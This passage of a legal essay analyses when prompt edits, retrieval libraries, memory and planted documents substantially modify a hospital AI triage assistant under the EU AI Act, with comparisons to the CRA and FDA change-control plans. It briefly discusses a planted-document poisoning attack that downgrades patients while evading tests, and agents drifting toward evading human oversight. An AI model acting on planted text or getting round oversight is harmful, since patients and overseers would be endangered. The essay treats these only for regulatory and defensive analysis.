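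| Technique | Not a criterion | Not a criterion | Version number and amount of code do not decide |
| Legal force | Not binding | Binding | The CRA is binding, the guidance is not |

For now, the guidance applies to the triage assistant's prompt only by analogy, though Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the Commission may later address how the CRA and the AI Act fit together. Schnurr, who wrote in June when only a draft existed, considers the guidance's method more useful for the AI Act than its thresholds, because the CRA deals only with cybersecurity. He also wants the two concepts aligned as far as possible, so that companies subject to both laws avoid redundant or conflicting assessments.

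A more serious limit of the analogy is that the criteria for software apply to updates, so they assume the product has already been altered and determine only whether the alteration is substantial. A CRA recital in the Official Journal of the EU (2024) gives the example of adding a new input element to an application, which can increase the risk because the manufacturer must then check what people enter. Adding a text box changes the application, but the dispute is about whether typing into the box can also change it. A defender of the input view could therefore accept the recital without conceding that prompts modify the system.

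### Schnurr's typology of changes

Schnurr's typology does mention prompts. It has four levels, and context appears on the same list as training:

- At the level of the model, it includes fine-tuning on different data, further training on human feedback, and unlearning, which is an attempt to remove something a model has learned.
- At the level of the system, it includes new data sources, external tools, agent scaffolding (software that lets a model carry out tasks in several steps) and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities.
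- Changes to safeguards include reconfigured filters, replaced guardrails and different safety thresholds.
- Organisational changes include new arrangements for human oversight and shifts in who monitors the system after release.

The organisational level is the most striking for the effect view. If a hospital stops having a senior nurse check the assistant's ratings, the change may affect compliance, because the Act requires human oversight, even though the software and the context stay the same. If a staffing decision can belong on the list, it's hard to see why a sentence in a system prompt could not.

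Schnurr also suggests criteria for when a change is likely to affect compliance. New functions would qualify if they create new or greater risks, and changes in behaviour would qualify if they significantly affect the system's performance or other qualities such as bias, robustness and interpretability. He recommends supporting these criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible, and with lists of changes that do and do not qualify. Requiring a significant effect goes beyond Article 3(23), which sets no minimum.

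All of this is a proposal for the Commission's guidelines, not a rule. A change that fits the typology might affect compliance, but someone would still have to show that it does and that the provider had not foreseen the change. Schnurr's entry for prompts is narrower than the effect view, although the stricter prompt in Change B might still qualify under his performance criteria.

The paper belongs to a project that received support or input from several members of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The centre discussed drafts with its corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups, and it states that they are not responsible for the contents. Companies that sell AI have an interest in how broadly the law defines modification, though it isn't obvious which definition would suit them. A broad one would burden their own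 updates but also make more of their customers legally responsible for the prompts they write.

### The five changes to the triage assistant

Change A, the pasted case history, is not a substantial modification under the effect view. The company expects such input, and a single case does not alter a success rate measured over many. If staff began pasting long histories for every patient, and the assistant recognised fewer urgent cases in long texts, the answer would depend on whether the company had foreseen histories of that length.

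Change B, the stricter system prompt, is the clearest candidate for a modification. Unless the company had foreseen such a prompt in its assessment, a fall from 95 to 88 would very probably affect compliance. The hospital would then become the assistant's provider under Article 25, even though the edit took only a minute.

For Change C, somebody has to find out how the new library affects the assistant. A new edition of the same clinical guidelines may leave the success rate unchanged, while guidelines from a health service that defines urgency differently might lower it. Article 15 covers security as well as accuracy. If the hospital replaced the library with access to the open web, the CRA criteria suggest a closer look even if the rate stayed at 95, because strangers could supply text through this new external dependency.

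In Change D, staff corrections might together have the same effect as the prompt in Change B. If the assistant stores 200 corrections and each lowers the success rate by 0.035 percentage points, the rate falls by 7 points, again from 95 to 88 percent. On the effect view, the hospital is not exempt from reassessment just because the change arose in memory, but it may be exempt if the company planned for this kind of learning in advance.

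Change E, the planted document, is harder for the effect view to handle. If the assistant never met the security requirement, a defender of the view can argue that the attack did not affect its compliance on that point. But an unusually skilful attack might still succeed against an assistant with appropriate protection. Under a strict version of the view, the result would be a substantial modification and the attacker would be the new provider. The sensible response is to delete the document and close the gap, and nobody would want to assess the poisoned version. The CRA guidance is more helpful on the repair, since an update that only fixes a vulnerability is generally not a substantial modification.

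### Whether the view covers too much

On this view, any prompt edit can be a substantial modification, but, as with ordinary queries, only if the change is unforeseen and affects compliance or purpose. A company that edits its prompts every week therefore won't necessarily need a new assessment every week. For example, an edit that makes the assistant address nurses more politely will normally meet neither condition.

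This answers the worry about constant reassessment better than the worry about constant testing. Nobody can tell exactly what a prompt will do from its wording, so a careful hospital would have to test every edit to learn that most of them don't matter. SCHUTZWERK recommends something similar under the CRA, a review of security-relevant differences before each release, and stresses that the review does not automatically decide the legal question. Software companies can fit such a review into their release procedures, but a ward manager with access to a settings page may have no such procedure. The hospital might discover weeks later that the manager's edit had made it the assistant's legal provider.

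Under both the Blue Guide and the CRA guidance, a modifier carrying out a new assessment does not have to repeat tests for aspects that the change does not affect. Addleshaw Goddard adds that if a modification by someone other than the manufacturer does not affect the cybersecurity of the whole product, the modifier's obligations cover only the modified part. This works well for a lift with a new door motor, because engineers have good reason to think that the cables are unaffected. It works less well for a language model, where a sentence about urgency might also alter how the assistant rates children or handles incomplete notes, so the hospital would need evidence before it could leave those tests out.

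The objection is stronger when a system's performance changes even though nobody has altered it. Schnurr describes a hospital with several linked AI systems. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it under a change plan declared in advance, so the update is probably not a substantial modification of that system. But the alarm system was validated on estimates made before the recalibration, so it may perform worse with the new ones.

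If only effects mattered, the alarm system would have been substantially modified without anyone altering it. But Article 3(23) requires a change to the system that then affects compliance, so the effect view can't ignore the route completely. Its defender still has to explain why a rewritten prompt changes the triage assistant while a shift in the incoming risk scores does not change the alarm system. One possible reason is that the provider tested the assistant with a particular prompt as part of its design, whereas the scores are the input the alarm system is meant to process. That is plausible for prompts but harder to apply to retrieved documents, which resemble both the prompt and the scores.

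### Changes without a date

The other main objection, made in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, is that product law assumes a distinct event of modification, which gradual change lacks. Someone replaces a part or releases an update, and the product is different from then on. Article 43(4) is consistent with this assumption, since it requires a new assessment "in the event of" a substantial modification. The 200 corrections in Change D do not fit it, because no single correction has a noticeable effect and there is no particular day on which the assessed assistant became a modified one.

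A defender of the effect view can reply that the objection uses the wrong comparison. The hospital will never find a substantial change by comparing the assistant each day with the day before, but if it always compares the assistant with the version the company assessed, it will eventually find a difference of 7 points, whether that difference arose in a minute or over six months. The accumulated difference is then the modification, and it is found when somebody measures it. Schnurr's proposal for periodic reassessment would provide regular occasions for measuring it.

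This reply shows how gradual change can be substantial, but not when the legal duties begin. A measurement in June may reveal a shift that was already substantial in April, and somebody would have to decide whether the hospital was using an unassessed system in the meantime. It is also unclear who would become the provider under Article 25, because dozens of nurses entered the corrections and the company's software turned them into notes. The hospital could say that its staff used the memory as the company intended, and the company could say that it never saw the corrections.

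## The view that it depends on what the first assessment covered

Suppose two hospitals add the same sentence to their triage assistants' system prompts, telling the assistant to mark a patient as urgent only if an hour's delay would be dangerous. The first hospital's supplier offered this sentence as one of three strictness settings, tested all three before release, and declared that the assistant recognises 93 of every 100 urgent patients with this setting. The second hospital's supplier tested only its standard prompt, with which the assistant recognises 95. Adding the sentence lowers that to 93. On the third reading of Article 3(23), the range view, the first hospital has chosen a setting, while the second may have substantially modified its system.

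The range view gives most weight to the words "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". On this view, a change of context can be a substantial modification only if it takes the system outside the assessed range, and a passing mention in the provider's files may not be enough to bring a change within that range. The change must also affect compliance or alter the intended purpose, so an untested but harmless prompt still isn't a substantial modification. The range view considers foresight first, whereas the effect view treats it mainly as an exception to consider once somebody has measured an effect.

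### The case for comparing a change with the assessment

Article 3(23) refers to the initial conformity assessment, which provides a fixed point of comparison, but it doesn't name any technique. Schnurr condenses the Blue Guide's test into a similar rule of thumb. One sign of a substantial modification is that the product has left the "envelope" of its original risk assessment and needs new protective measures. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a philosophy paper on AI systems that change after release, also describes an assessed envelope. It treats substantial modification as a rule about identity, which determines when a system is still legally the one the provider assessed.

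The technique used to change a system is a poor guide to whether the change counts as a modification, as one of Schnurr's variants of the recruiting case shows. The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Although every weight may be different, Schnurr thinks the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update or whether the exemption for continued learning covers it. If an entirely new model can fall within the assessed range, so can a new prompt, and a prompt outside that range can still count as a modification even if the weights stay the same.

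The range view is also more practical for hospitals, which can first check whether the instructions for use permit a prompt edit and need further tests only if they don't. On the effect view, a hospital may have to test the edited prompt to learn whether it has modified the assistant. Schnurr warns that a very broad definition would discourage companies from improving their systems, but a provider that plans its updates in advance avoids much of that problem.

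The range view requires an initial assessment. Schnurr points out that general-purpose chatbots usually have none, so there is no assessed range to compare them with. The view therefore can't be applied to a retailer that starts using an ordinary chatbot to rank job applicants, although Article 25(1)(c) covers that case separately.

### Anticipated behaviour, continued learning and drift

The most detailed version of the range view is in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, which applies it to agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. The paper distinguishes three kinds of change during operation:

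- **Anticipated adaptive behaviour** is not a substantial modification. Examples are choosing tools from a documented catalogue, retrieval, and in-context learning within a session. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from the context. If a nurse corrects the layout of two summaries, for instance, the assistant may get the third right, although its weights haven't changed. The provider must have foreseen, tested, documented and risk-assessed the behaviour.
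- **Continuous learning after release** is a candidate for substantial modification if the initial assessment did not foresee and test it. Here the system updates its weights with data from its use, for example by fine-tuning on conversations with users.
- **Emergent behavioural drift** is the hardest case. An agent might find new ways to use its tools, combine them for work outside its documented uses, or develop ways around human oversight. It might also build up a memory across sessions that gradually shifts what it does.

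The paper partly sorts these changes by how they happen, but most of the outcomes depend on whether the provider foresaw the change. Retrieval that the provider never tested would not meet the paper's own conditions for anticipated behaviour, while Article 43(4) can protect weight updates that the provider described in advance. How a change happens matters mainly because it affects how easily the provider can foresee it. For example, a provider that can list the twelve tools an agent may use still can't list what six months of notes will contain.

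This is the difficulty in Change D, where staff corrections build up in the triage assistant's memory. A company that gives its product a memory foresees that notes will accumulate, but it may not foresee their combined effect. It can still set a limit in advance. Suppose the initial assessment allows the memory to grow as long as the assistant recognises at least 94 percent of urgent patients. If the rate starts at 95 percent and each correction lowers it by 0.035 percentage points, the 29th correction takes it from 94.02 to 93.985 percent, which is outside the assessed range.

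A documented limit therefore makes it possible, at least in principle, to date a gradual change, though the hospital still has to notice when the assistant crosses that limit. The provider can also restrict the memory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that in February 2026 the Spanish data protection authority published guidance on agents that calls for strict retention periods and for separating memory between users. The authority was concerned with personal data, but an expiry date also limits drift. If staff add 200 corrections over 180 days and each expires after 14 days, the memory holds about 16 at a time. On the same assumptions, the rate stays near 94.5 percent.

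### Whether a system with a growing memory "continues to learn"

The provider might also rely on Article 43(4), which exempts predetermined changes in systems that "continue to learn". The Act's articles don't define "learn", but the European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains it as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

The triage assistant with a memory fits this description fairly well. After 200 corrections it may rate chest pain differently, though no one has reprogrammed it. The recital doesn't mention weights, and a nurse would probably say the assistant had learned. *AI Agents Under EU Law* supports a broad reading in its introduction, which takes "adaptiveness after deployment" in the definition of an AI system to include in-context learning and accumulated memory.

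The same paper also gives some support to the narrow reading, because its account of continuous learning concentrates on updates to weights and decision boundaries. This matches how engineers usually use the term and the Act's definition of training data, which refers to "learnable parameters". The recital describes changes "to the algorithm and the performance", and stored notes arguably change only the performance. If reading stored notes counts as learning, an ordinary program that looks up a customer's past orders might be learning too.

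The broad reading seems somewhat stronger for persistent memory. The recital gives the Act's own explanation of the word, and a system that turns corrections into later behaviour does more than look up a record. The argument is weaker for in-context learning within a session, since the assistant starts afresh each time. A rewritten system prompt doesn't qualify, because a manager makes the change, not an automatic process.

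Often the answer makes no difference. If the provider described the memory in detail and tested its limits, changes within those limits are exempt under either Article 43(4) or Article 3(23). If the provider never considered the memory, neither provision helps.

Whether a system with a growing memory counts as a learning system could matter if the provider foresaw the growth but did not describe it in the detail that Article 43(4) requires. The general exclusion for changes that were "foreseen or planned" should still be available, because Article 43(4) only lists changes that "shall not constitute" a substantial modification. It doesn't turn every other change in a learning system into one. One could argue, however, that Article 43(4) sets a stricter standard for learning systems, so the general exclusion is not enough for them. The provider would then be better off arguing that its product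 doesn't learn. A provider can avoid the dispute by describing the memory's growth in the detail that Article 43(4) requires.

Colorado's legislature considered a similar exemption for its first AI act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Senate Judiciary Amendment L 001* (2024) exempted changes that resulted from continued learning if the deployer or its contractor had predetermined them at the initial impact assessment. That act is no longer law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the governor signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), an "intentional and substantial modification" is a deliberate change that materially alters a system's intended, documented, advertised,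 configured or contracted use. The definition doesn't exempt predetermined learning, but an exemption is also less necessary, because unplanned drift isn't deliberate and a fall in accuracy alone doesn't change a system's use.

### What a provider must do to foresee a new library

How much a provider must write down is easiest to see in Change C, where a new collection of guidelines replaces the assistant's library. Imagine two versions of the provider's technical documentation. One contains only the sentence "The library may be updated". The other sets these conditions:

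- *Sources.* The library may contain only current guidelines on adult emergency care from two named national bodies, and nothing from the open web.
- *Tests.* Before using a new library, the hospital runs the assistant on 400 past cases that doctors rated as urgent.
- *Limits.* The assistant must recognise at least 376 of the 400, or 94 percent. Otherwise the hospital keeps the old library.

The detailed version also includes a signed report showing that the provider tried this procedure on two editions of the guidelines before release. The hospital then considers three possible replacements.

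| New library | Documentation with one sentence | Documentation with sources, tests and limits |
|---|---|---|
| New edition from a named body, 381 of 400 cases recognised | Foreseen on a literal reading, but without any supporting test | Inside the assessed range |
| Guidelines from a foreign health service that defines urgency differently, 379 recognised | Foreseen on a literal reading, though the provider never considered the different definition | Outside the range, because the source is not permitted |
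| New edition from a named body, 352 recognised | Foreseen on a literal reading, despite the fall to 88 percent | Outside the range, because the library fails the test |

The second library falls outside the range detailed in the first assessment, but it isn't automatically a substantial modification. Someone still has to find out whether it affects compliance. The assistant passed the accuracy test, but the foreign definition of urgency might cause errors that the test's 400 cases don't reveal.

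One can reasonably argue that the single sentence is enough. A company that writes that the library may be updated has foreseen an update, in the ordinary sense of the word. The definition also reads "foreseen or planned", so foresight without a plan should suffice.

The stronger argument is that the provider has to foresee the change "in the initial conformity assessment", which exists to show that the system meets the requirements. If the provider mentions another library without testing it, there is no evidence of how the assistant performs with that library. On the literal reading, the hospital could introduce the third library without a new assessment, even though the assistant would then miss 48 of the 400 urgent patients instead of about 20.

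The documentation rules support the same view. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists a detailed description of predetermined changes and test reports on them, which the responsible people must have dated and signed. Under Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed such changes. These provisions don't formally define "foreseen" in Article 3(23), so a provider could argue for a lower standard. But the detailed documentation would meet either standard, and it closely resembles the change plans that medical device makers get authorised in advance.

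### A range that covers everything, or almost nothing

If the provider defines the range, it can try to make the range so broad that nothing falls outside it. The triage company might write that hospitals may use any system prompt and any documents, and then claim that it foresaw every later change.

But the Act's requirements apply across the whole range that the provider claims. "Any system prompt" includes one that tells the assistant never to mark a patient as urgent, which would make it miss every urgent patient. The company couldn't truthfully declare 95 percent for that range. It would have to narrow the range, prevent dangerous prompts or declare much worse performance. If an anticipated prompt makes the assistant breach Article 15, the change may not be a substantial modification, but the assistant still doesn't comply and the company is still its provider.

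This reply depends on somebody checking that the provider's tests match the range it claims. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out the assessment alone, so no outsider confirms this before release. An authority might discover a mismatch only after patients have been harmed. If the triage assistant is also a medical device that needs third-party assessment, a notified body can object earlier. Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. This would help with systems that providers assess themselves, though he adds that regulators should weigh it against the extra burden on companies.

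The provider can also make the range very narrow. It could test one prompt and leave the prompt field open, so that any hospital that edits a sentence of the prompt risks becoming the legal provider. Article 3(23) makes this possible because it depends on what the provider foresaw, not on what it should have foreseen, but the Act's definition of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" uses an objective standard.

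Change E shows how this view could have the odd result of rewarding carelessness. If a company tests its assistant against planted documents during its assessment, a successful attack of that kind is arguably foreseen. But if the company never considers the possibility and a planted document causes the assistant to downgrade patients, the change is unforeseen, and on a literal reading the attacker could replace the company as provider. Courts could avoid this result by treating a change as foreseen whenever Articles 9 and 15 required the provider to consider it. That would be sensible, but it would add to the text of the definition.

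A broad range has another drawback even when the provider has tested all of it. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a permitted change can still mislead the people who use a system. They describe "update opacity", in which experts can't tell why a system now gives a different output for the same input. A nurse who has learned when to trust the triage assistant may misjudge it after the hospital selects a stricter setting, even though the original assessment covered that setting. Nurses who move between the two hospitals could face a similar problem, because the same product may behave differently at each.

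Ferrario and Hatherley propose thresholds for telling users about changes that affect how far they should rely on the system, since announcing every change would overload hospital staff. Colorado's new law similarly requires developers to notify deployers of "material updates" likely to affect a system's outputs or performance. Neither approach makes every such change a reason for a new assessment.

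### Contexts that nobody tested

A provider that chooses a sensible range still can't test everything in it. If a model's vocabulary contains 100,000 tokens, an instruction of 20 tokens has this many possible forms:

100,000²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

Nearly all possible prompts are nonsense, but restricting the choices can still leave too many to test. If a provider offers 20 optional sentences that a hospital can switch on or off, there are 2²⁰ possible prompts, or about 1.05 million. Testing each one on 400 cases would take roughly 420 million runs.

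The Act doesn't require this. Article 9 refers to predefined metrics and probabilistic thresholds, which suit tests on a sample. Engineers likewise approve a lift for a maximum load without trying every combination of passengers, because they know that what matters is the passengers' weight, not who they are. A language model's provider has less reason to assume that two similar sentences will have similar effects, so a successful test of one is weaker evidence about the other.

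The provider can narrow the range. Three fixed strictness settings are much easier to test than a free-text field. Nurses will still type whatever they need to, so the provider should test the assistant on a varied sample of real notes, including long, incomplete and misspelled ones. When a hospital wants something outside the tested settings, it can ask the provider to assess that change. The hospital loses some flexibility, but it knows when it risks becoming a provider itself.

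This approach works less well for agents that choose their own tools and keep a memory. *AI Agents Under EU Law* describes existing evaluation methods as inadequate even for language models that do a single task, partly because researchers often use other models as judges despite those models' known biases. It finds almost no validated methods for systems made up of several agents. Even a provider acting in good faith may therefore be unable to show the limits of what the first assessment covered.

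The paper recommends regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with the original assessment, and thresholds that trigger a reassessment. It concludes that a provider that can't trace drift in a high-risk agent can't lawfully place the agent on the EU market. The paper described this as the current legal position in April 2026, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the underlying requirements to December 2027 at the earliest.

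## How medical device law treats planned and unplanned software changes

US medical device law already applies a version of the range view. A manufacturer can describe future changes to a device in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) and ask the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), to authorise the plan together with the device. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Under an older rule, whether any other change needs a new application depends on how it could affect the device's safety or effectiveness.

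### When a changed device needs a new submission

Many devices reach the US market through a premarket notification, or 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device. Riskier devices need premarket approval. A third route, De Novo, is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market.

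The manufacturer of a device with 510(k) clearance needs a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or for a major change in intended use. This rule comes from a federal regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) quotes. The rule for devices with premarket approval is broader and covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless an exception applies.

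This is close to the effect view. The regulation lists changes in design, material, energy source and manufacturing process only as examples, and it doesn't require that the code change or the model be retrained. The word "could" means that the manufacturer has to decide whether a change needs a new 510(k) before releasing it. Suppose the triage assistant's company sells it in the United States as a cleared device and wants to send every hospital the stricter system prompt from Change B. The company can't release the prompt and wait to see whether the assistant's recognition of urgent patients falls from 95 to 88 in 100. If a fall of that size is a real possibility, it needs a new 510(k) first.

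Under the FDA's separate 2017 guidance on software changes, a manufacturer decides whether a change needs a submission by considering whether the change creates a new risk of significant harm, requires a new safeguard against such harm, or could significantly affect clinical performance. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity normally needs no submission. When the manufacturer concludes that it doesn't need to submit, it records the change in its quality system, the procedures by which it controls design and production.

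### The three parts of a plan

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) into statute in December 2022. A change that would otherwise need a new submission doesn't need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. In the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA official Jessica Paulsen explained that the statute covers all types of device and that plans are optional. A manufacturer without a plan makes a new submission for each change that requires one.

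The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The guidance isn't binding. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the three parts that the FDA expects:

- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make. For each one, the manufacturer states how often it expects to make the change, whether software or a person will carry it out, and whether it will apply to every device or only at certain sites.
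- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers the handling of data, retraining, performance tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and the procedure for updating devices and informing users.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias, first individually and then in combination.

The FDA recommends planning only a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to verify. The changes should aim to maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness, and they must stay within its intended use. Suitable changes may include improving performance by retraining on more data of the same type, accepting the same type of input from new sources, and better adapting the device to a group of patients for whom the manufacturer previously had too little data.

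One of the FDA's invented examples is software that analyses images of skin lesions. The manufacturer tested it with one camera, and its plan allows other devices whose cameras meet a minimum specification. Two new smartphones meet the specification and pass the tests, so the manufacturer can add them without a new submission. It would need a new submission before using a thermographic camera, which records heat, because the plan doesn't include that technology. It would also need one before releasing a version for patients, because the plan only covers the risks of use by healthcare providers.

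The two smartphones are relevant to the question of context because the FDA describes no retraining or other change to the model for either. In an appendix, the FDA also suggests that manufacturers consider whether retraining is needed for each part of the software they plan to modify. A change without retraining can therefore be significant enough to need either an authorised plan or a new submission. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that only retraining modifies an AI product, though it doesn't show that a document or a prompt is part of the product. The December 2024 text doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents or language models.

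Even an improvement can require a new submission. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that assists with ultrasound examinations of the shoulder, and it performs better for some children. The device was already authorised for children, but the plan didn't include this change and the FDA hasn't reviewed the evidence for it, so the manufacturer has to apply before it can advertise the improvement.

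### Changes outside the plan and changes that fail

If the plan doesn't list a change, the ordinary rule applies, and the manufacturer may find that the change isn't significant and needs no submission. If the plan lists the change but the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, it will probably have to make a submission, because a plan contains only changes that would generally need one without the plan.

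The FDA illustrates this with software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the model for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. A reference standard is the method for establishing the right answer in each test case, such as the judgement of a panel of doctors. The manufacturer needs a new submission, even though the FDA authorised the change itself, because the FDA hasn't agreed to this way of testing it.

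If a test fails, the manufacturer normally has to record the failure and not make the change, and it must commit to this in the protocol. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, points out that this applies only to an "unresolvable failure". If the manufacturer investigates and finds a cause unrelated to the plan, it may run the test again.

Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that nobody may sell across state lines. The FDA can seek to seize the devices or obtain an injunction. It also expects most changes to the plan itself to need a new submission.

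### An invented plan for a new library

The triage company might write the following plan for Change C, the new library of clinical guidelines. The plan and all its figures are invented. In this example, when the FDA cleared the assistant, it recognised 1,520 of 1,600 urgent patients (95 percent) and wrongly marked 480 of 2,400 non-urgent patients (20 percent) as urgent.

| Part of the plan | What the company commits itself to |
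|---|---|
| Permitted sources | New editions of adult emergency guidelines from two named national bodies. The company excludes any edition that changes the definition of an urgent patient |
| Installation | Company staff install the same library at every hospital, at most four times a year |
| Fixed test set | 4,000 past cases from eight hospitals, which a panel of three doctors has rated. The staff who prepare the library never see the cases |
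| Pass marks | The assistant recognises at least 1,507 of the 1,600 urgent patients, including at least 279 of the 300 who are over 75, and marks no more than 528 of the 2,400 others as urgent |
| Security | Staff check the publisher's digital signature on each document and search the text for hidden instructions |
| Rollback | The company checks 500 urgent patients a month. If the assistant recognised fewer than 460, the company restores the previous library within 24 hours |
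| Notice to users | A week before installation, hospitals receive the test results and examples of symptoms that the assistant will now rate differently |

The pass mark of 1,507 comes from a short calculation. A test on a sample gives only an estimate of how often the assistant recognises urgent patients in general. If it recognises a proportion p of n patients, a common approximation for the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is:

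p − 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The company wants this lower end to be at least 93 percent. If the assistant recognises 1,507 of 1,600 patients, p is 94.19 percent and the lower end is 93.04 percent. If it recognises 1,506, the lower end is 92.97 percent, just too low. A smaller test would give a less precise estimate. If the assistant recognised 376 of 400 patients, or 94 percent, the lower end would be only 91.7 percent.

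The limit on false alarms is necessary because a library could otherwise get a perfect score by leading the assistant to label every patient urgent. The assistant would then recognise all 1,600 urgent patients but be useless for triage. The FDA similarly advises manufacturers to test whether a gain in one measure causes an unacceptable loss in another. The separate mark for patients over 75 prevents good results for younger patients from hiding poor results for older ones.

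The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose three editions reduce the number of urgent patients the assistant recognises from 1,520 to 1,514, then 1,507, then 1,500. Each edition recognises at most seven fewer patients than the one before, so each change might look harmless. But the third edition falls below the pass mark, which the company based on the performance it wants the assistant to keep, not on the previous edition. The company therefore keeps the second edition.

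The fixed test set is the reason to exclude editions that redefine urgency, even though the company replaces the library to keep up with medical opinion. If a new edition treats a certain kind of chest pain as urgent for the first time, the panel's old ratings are wrong for those patients, and the assistant would score worse for following the new guidance correctly. The doctors would have to rate the cases again, which would change the reference standard, as in the ventilator example. The company could try to include a procedure for new ratings in the original plan, but the FDA would then have to authorise a test whose right answers nobody yet knows.

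The FDA might not accept this plan. A new edition from a named publisher resembles a new smartphone that meets a minimum specification, and guidelines from the open web resemble the thermographic camera. But a camera specification describes the input fairly completely, while two documents from the same publisher, with the same format and length, can give opposite advice, so most of the assurance has to come from the tests. The protocol would also look unusual, because one of its four standard components covers retraining and this change involves none. The FDA lets manufacturers add other components, so the company could instead describe how its software divides the guidelines into passages and selects which ones to retrieve.

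The company could easily describe and test Change B's stricter prompt, but a planned change should also maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. A prompt that reduces crowding by missing seven more urgent patients in every 100 does neither, unless the company can show that shorter waits help patients more than the missed cases harm them.

### Why notes and planted documents are hard to plan for

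In Change D, staff corrections build up in the assistant's memory. In principle, a plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, that differ between hospitals and never stop. The FDA is willing to consider such plans and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic changes. MiRa Jacobs, another official in the FDA webinar, acknowledged that automatic changes are more complex. Her remarks concern automatic modifications in general, but a memory that accumulates corrections automatically has the same features.

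The company would have to describe specific changes without knowing what the corrections will be. It can write that staff may correct the assistant's ratings, but this describes only how staff may make changes. The impact assessment is even harder, because the FDA recommends examining how each change affects the others. With 200 corrections, there are 200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs to examine, not counting larger combinations.

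Testing is a more manageable problem if the company gives up immediate learning. Suppose the assistant stores corrections without using them, and each week the company adds the new ones to a test copy and runs the 4,000 test cases. If staff enter 200 corrections over 180 days, the company runs 104,000 cases across 26 batches, compared with 800,000 if it tested after every correction. A batch that fails never enters the working assistant's memory. Each update then has a date, a test result and an earlier version to restore. However, a nurse who corrects a dangerous mistake on Monday may see the assistant repeat it until the following week.

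Even then, a fixed test set may not cover what a correction changed. If a nurse corrects the assistant's handling of a rare poisoning and none of the 4,000 cases involves that poison, the batch will pass whether the correction is right or wrong. Each hospital would also have its own memory, so a good result at one would be weak evidence about another. The company would also have to decide what counts as a new version. Under US rules, a new version of many devices needs a new unique device identifier, the code that lets hospitals and regulators trace a product. Issuing new identifiers is practical for four libraries a year, but hardly for a memory that changes every day.

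Change E, the planted document, doesn't belong in a plan as a permitted change, because an attack isn't a way of maintaining safety. The company can plan its defences, and the invented plan includes some, such as checking signatures and restoring an earlier library. The tests are a weaker defence, because an attacker could write a document that affects only patients with an unusual combination of symptoms, and the assistant could still pass every test. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider how to prevent malicious additions to the data they use for training and testing. A retrieval library needs similar protection for as long as the assistant is in use.

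### The FDA's work on generative AI devices

According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee first met in 2024 to consider devices based on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images, over their whole lifecycle, and it discussed digital mental health devices in 2025. In an executive summary, the FDA acknowledged that there were still "open questions on the approach to regulating" these products and stated that the summary didn't propose any policy.

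On 18 August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, it leaves open whether its ideas fit within the FDA's existing legal powers. So it can't settle whether a new prompt or library needs a submission. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the subjects of the FDA paper's 26 questions as risk, evaluation before release, monitoring after release, files on foundation models, and agents. Change control isn't listed separately, although monitoring and agents both involve it.

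The paper's proposed risk framework combines a device's clinical significance with its autonomy. Innolitics describes the autonomy scale as running from information that doesn't direct any action, through information that does, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The triage assistant probably belongs in the second group, because it suggests how soon a doctor should see a patient. If the company gave it access to the waiting list and a hospital prompted it to reorder the list itself, it would move up the scale even though its weights hadn't changed. A regulator that set its requirements by autonomy would have a reason to consider that prompt.

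The FDA proposes a "competency assessment" for evaluation before release. The law firm Katten explains that the idea comes from the training of physicians and has two stages, benchmark tests outside the clinic and then confirmation in clinical use. The comparison could support a relaxed approach to changes in the guidelines an assistant retrieves, provided the assistant can recognize faulty ones. Doctors don't retake their examinations whenever guidelines change, but this relies on a competent doctor usually noticing an obvious error in a new guideline. The company would have to show that its assistant does so too, for instance by including faulty guidelines in the tests.

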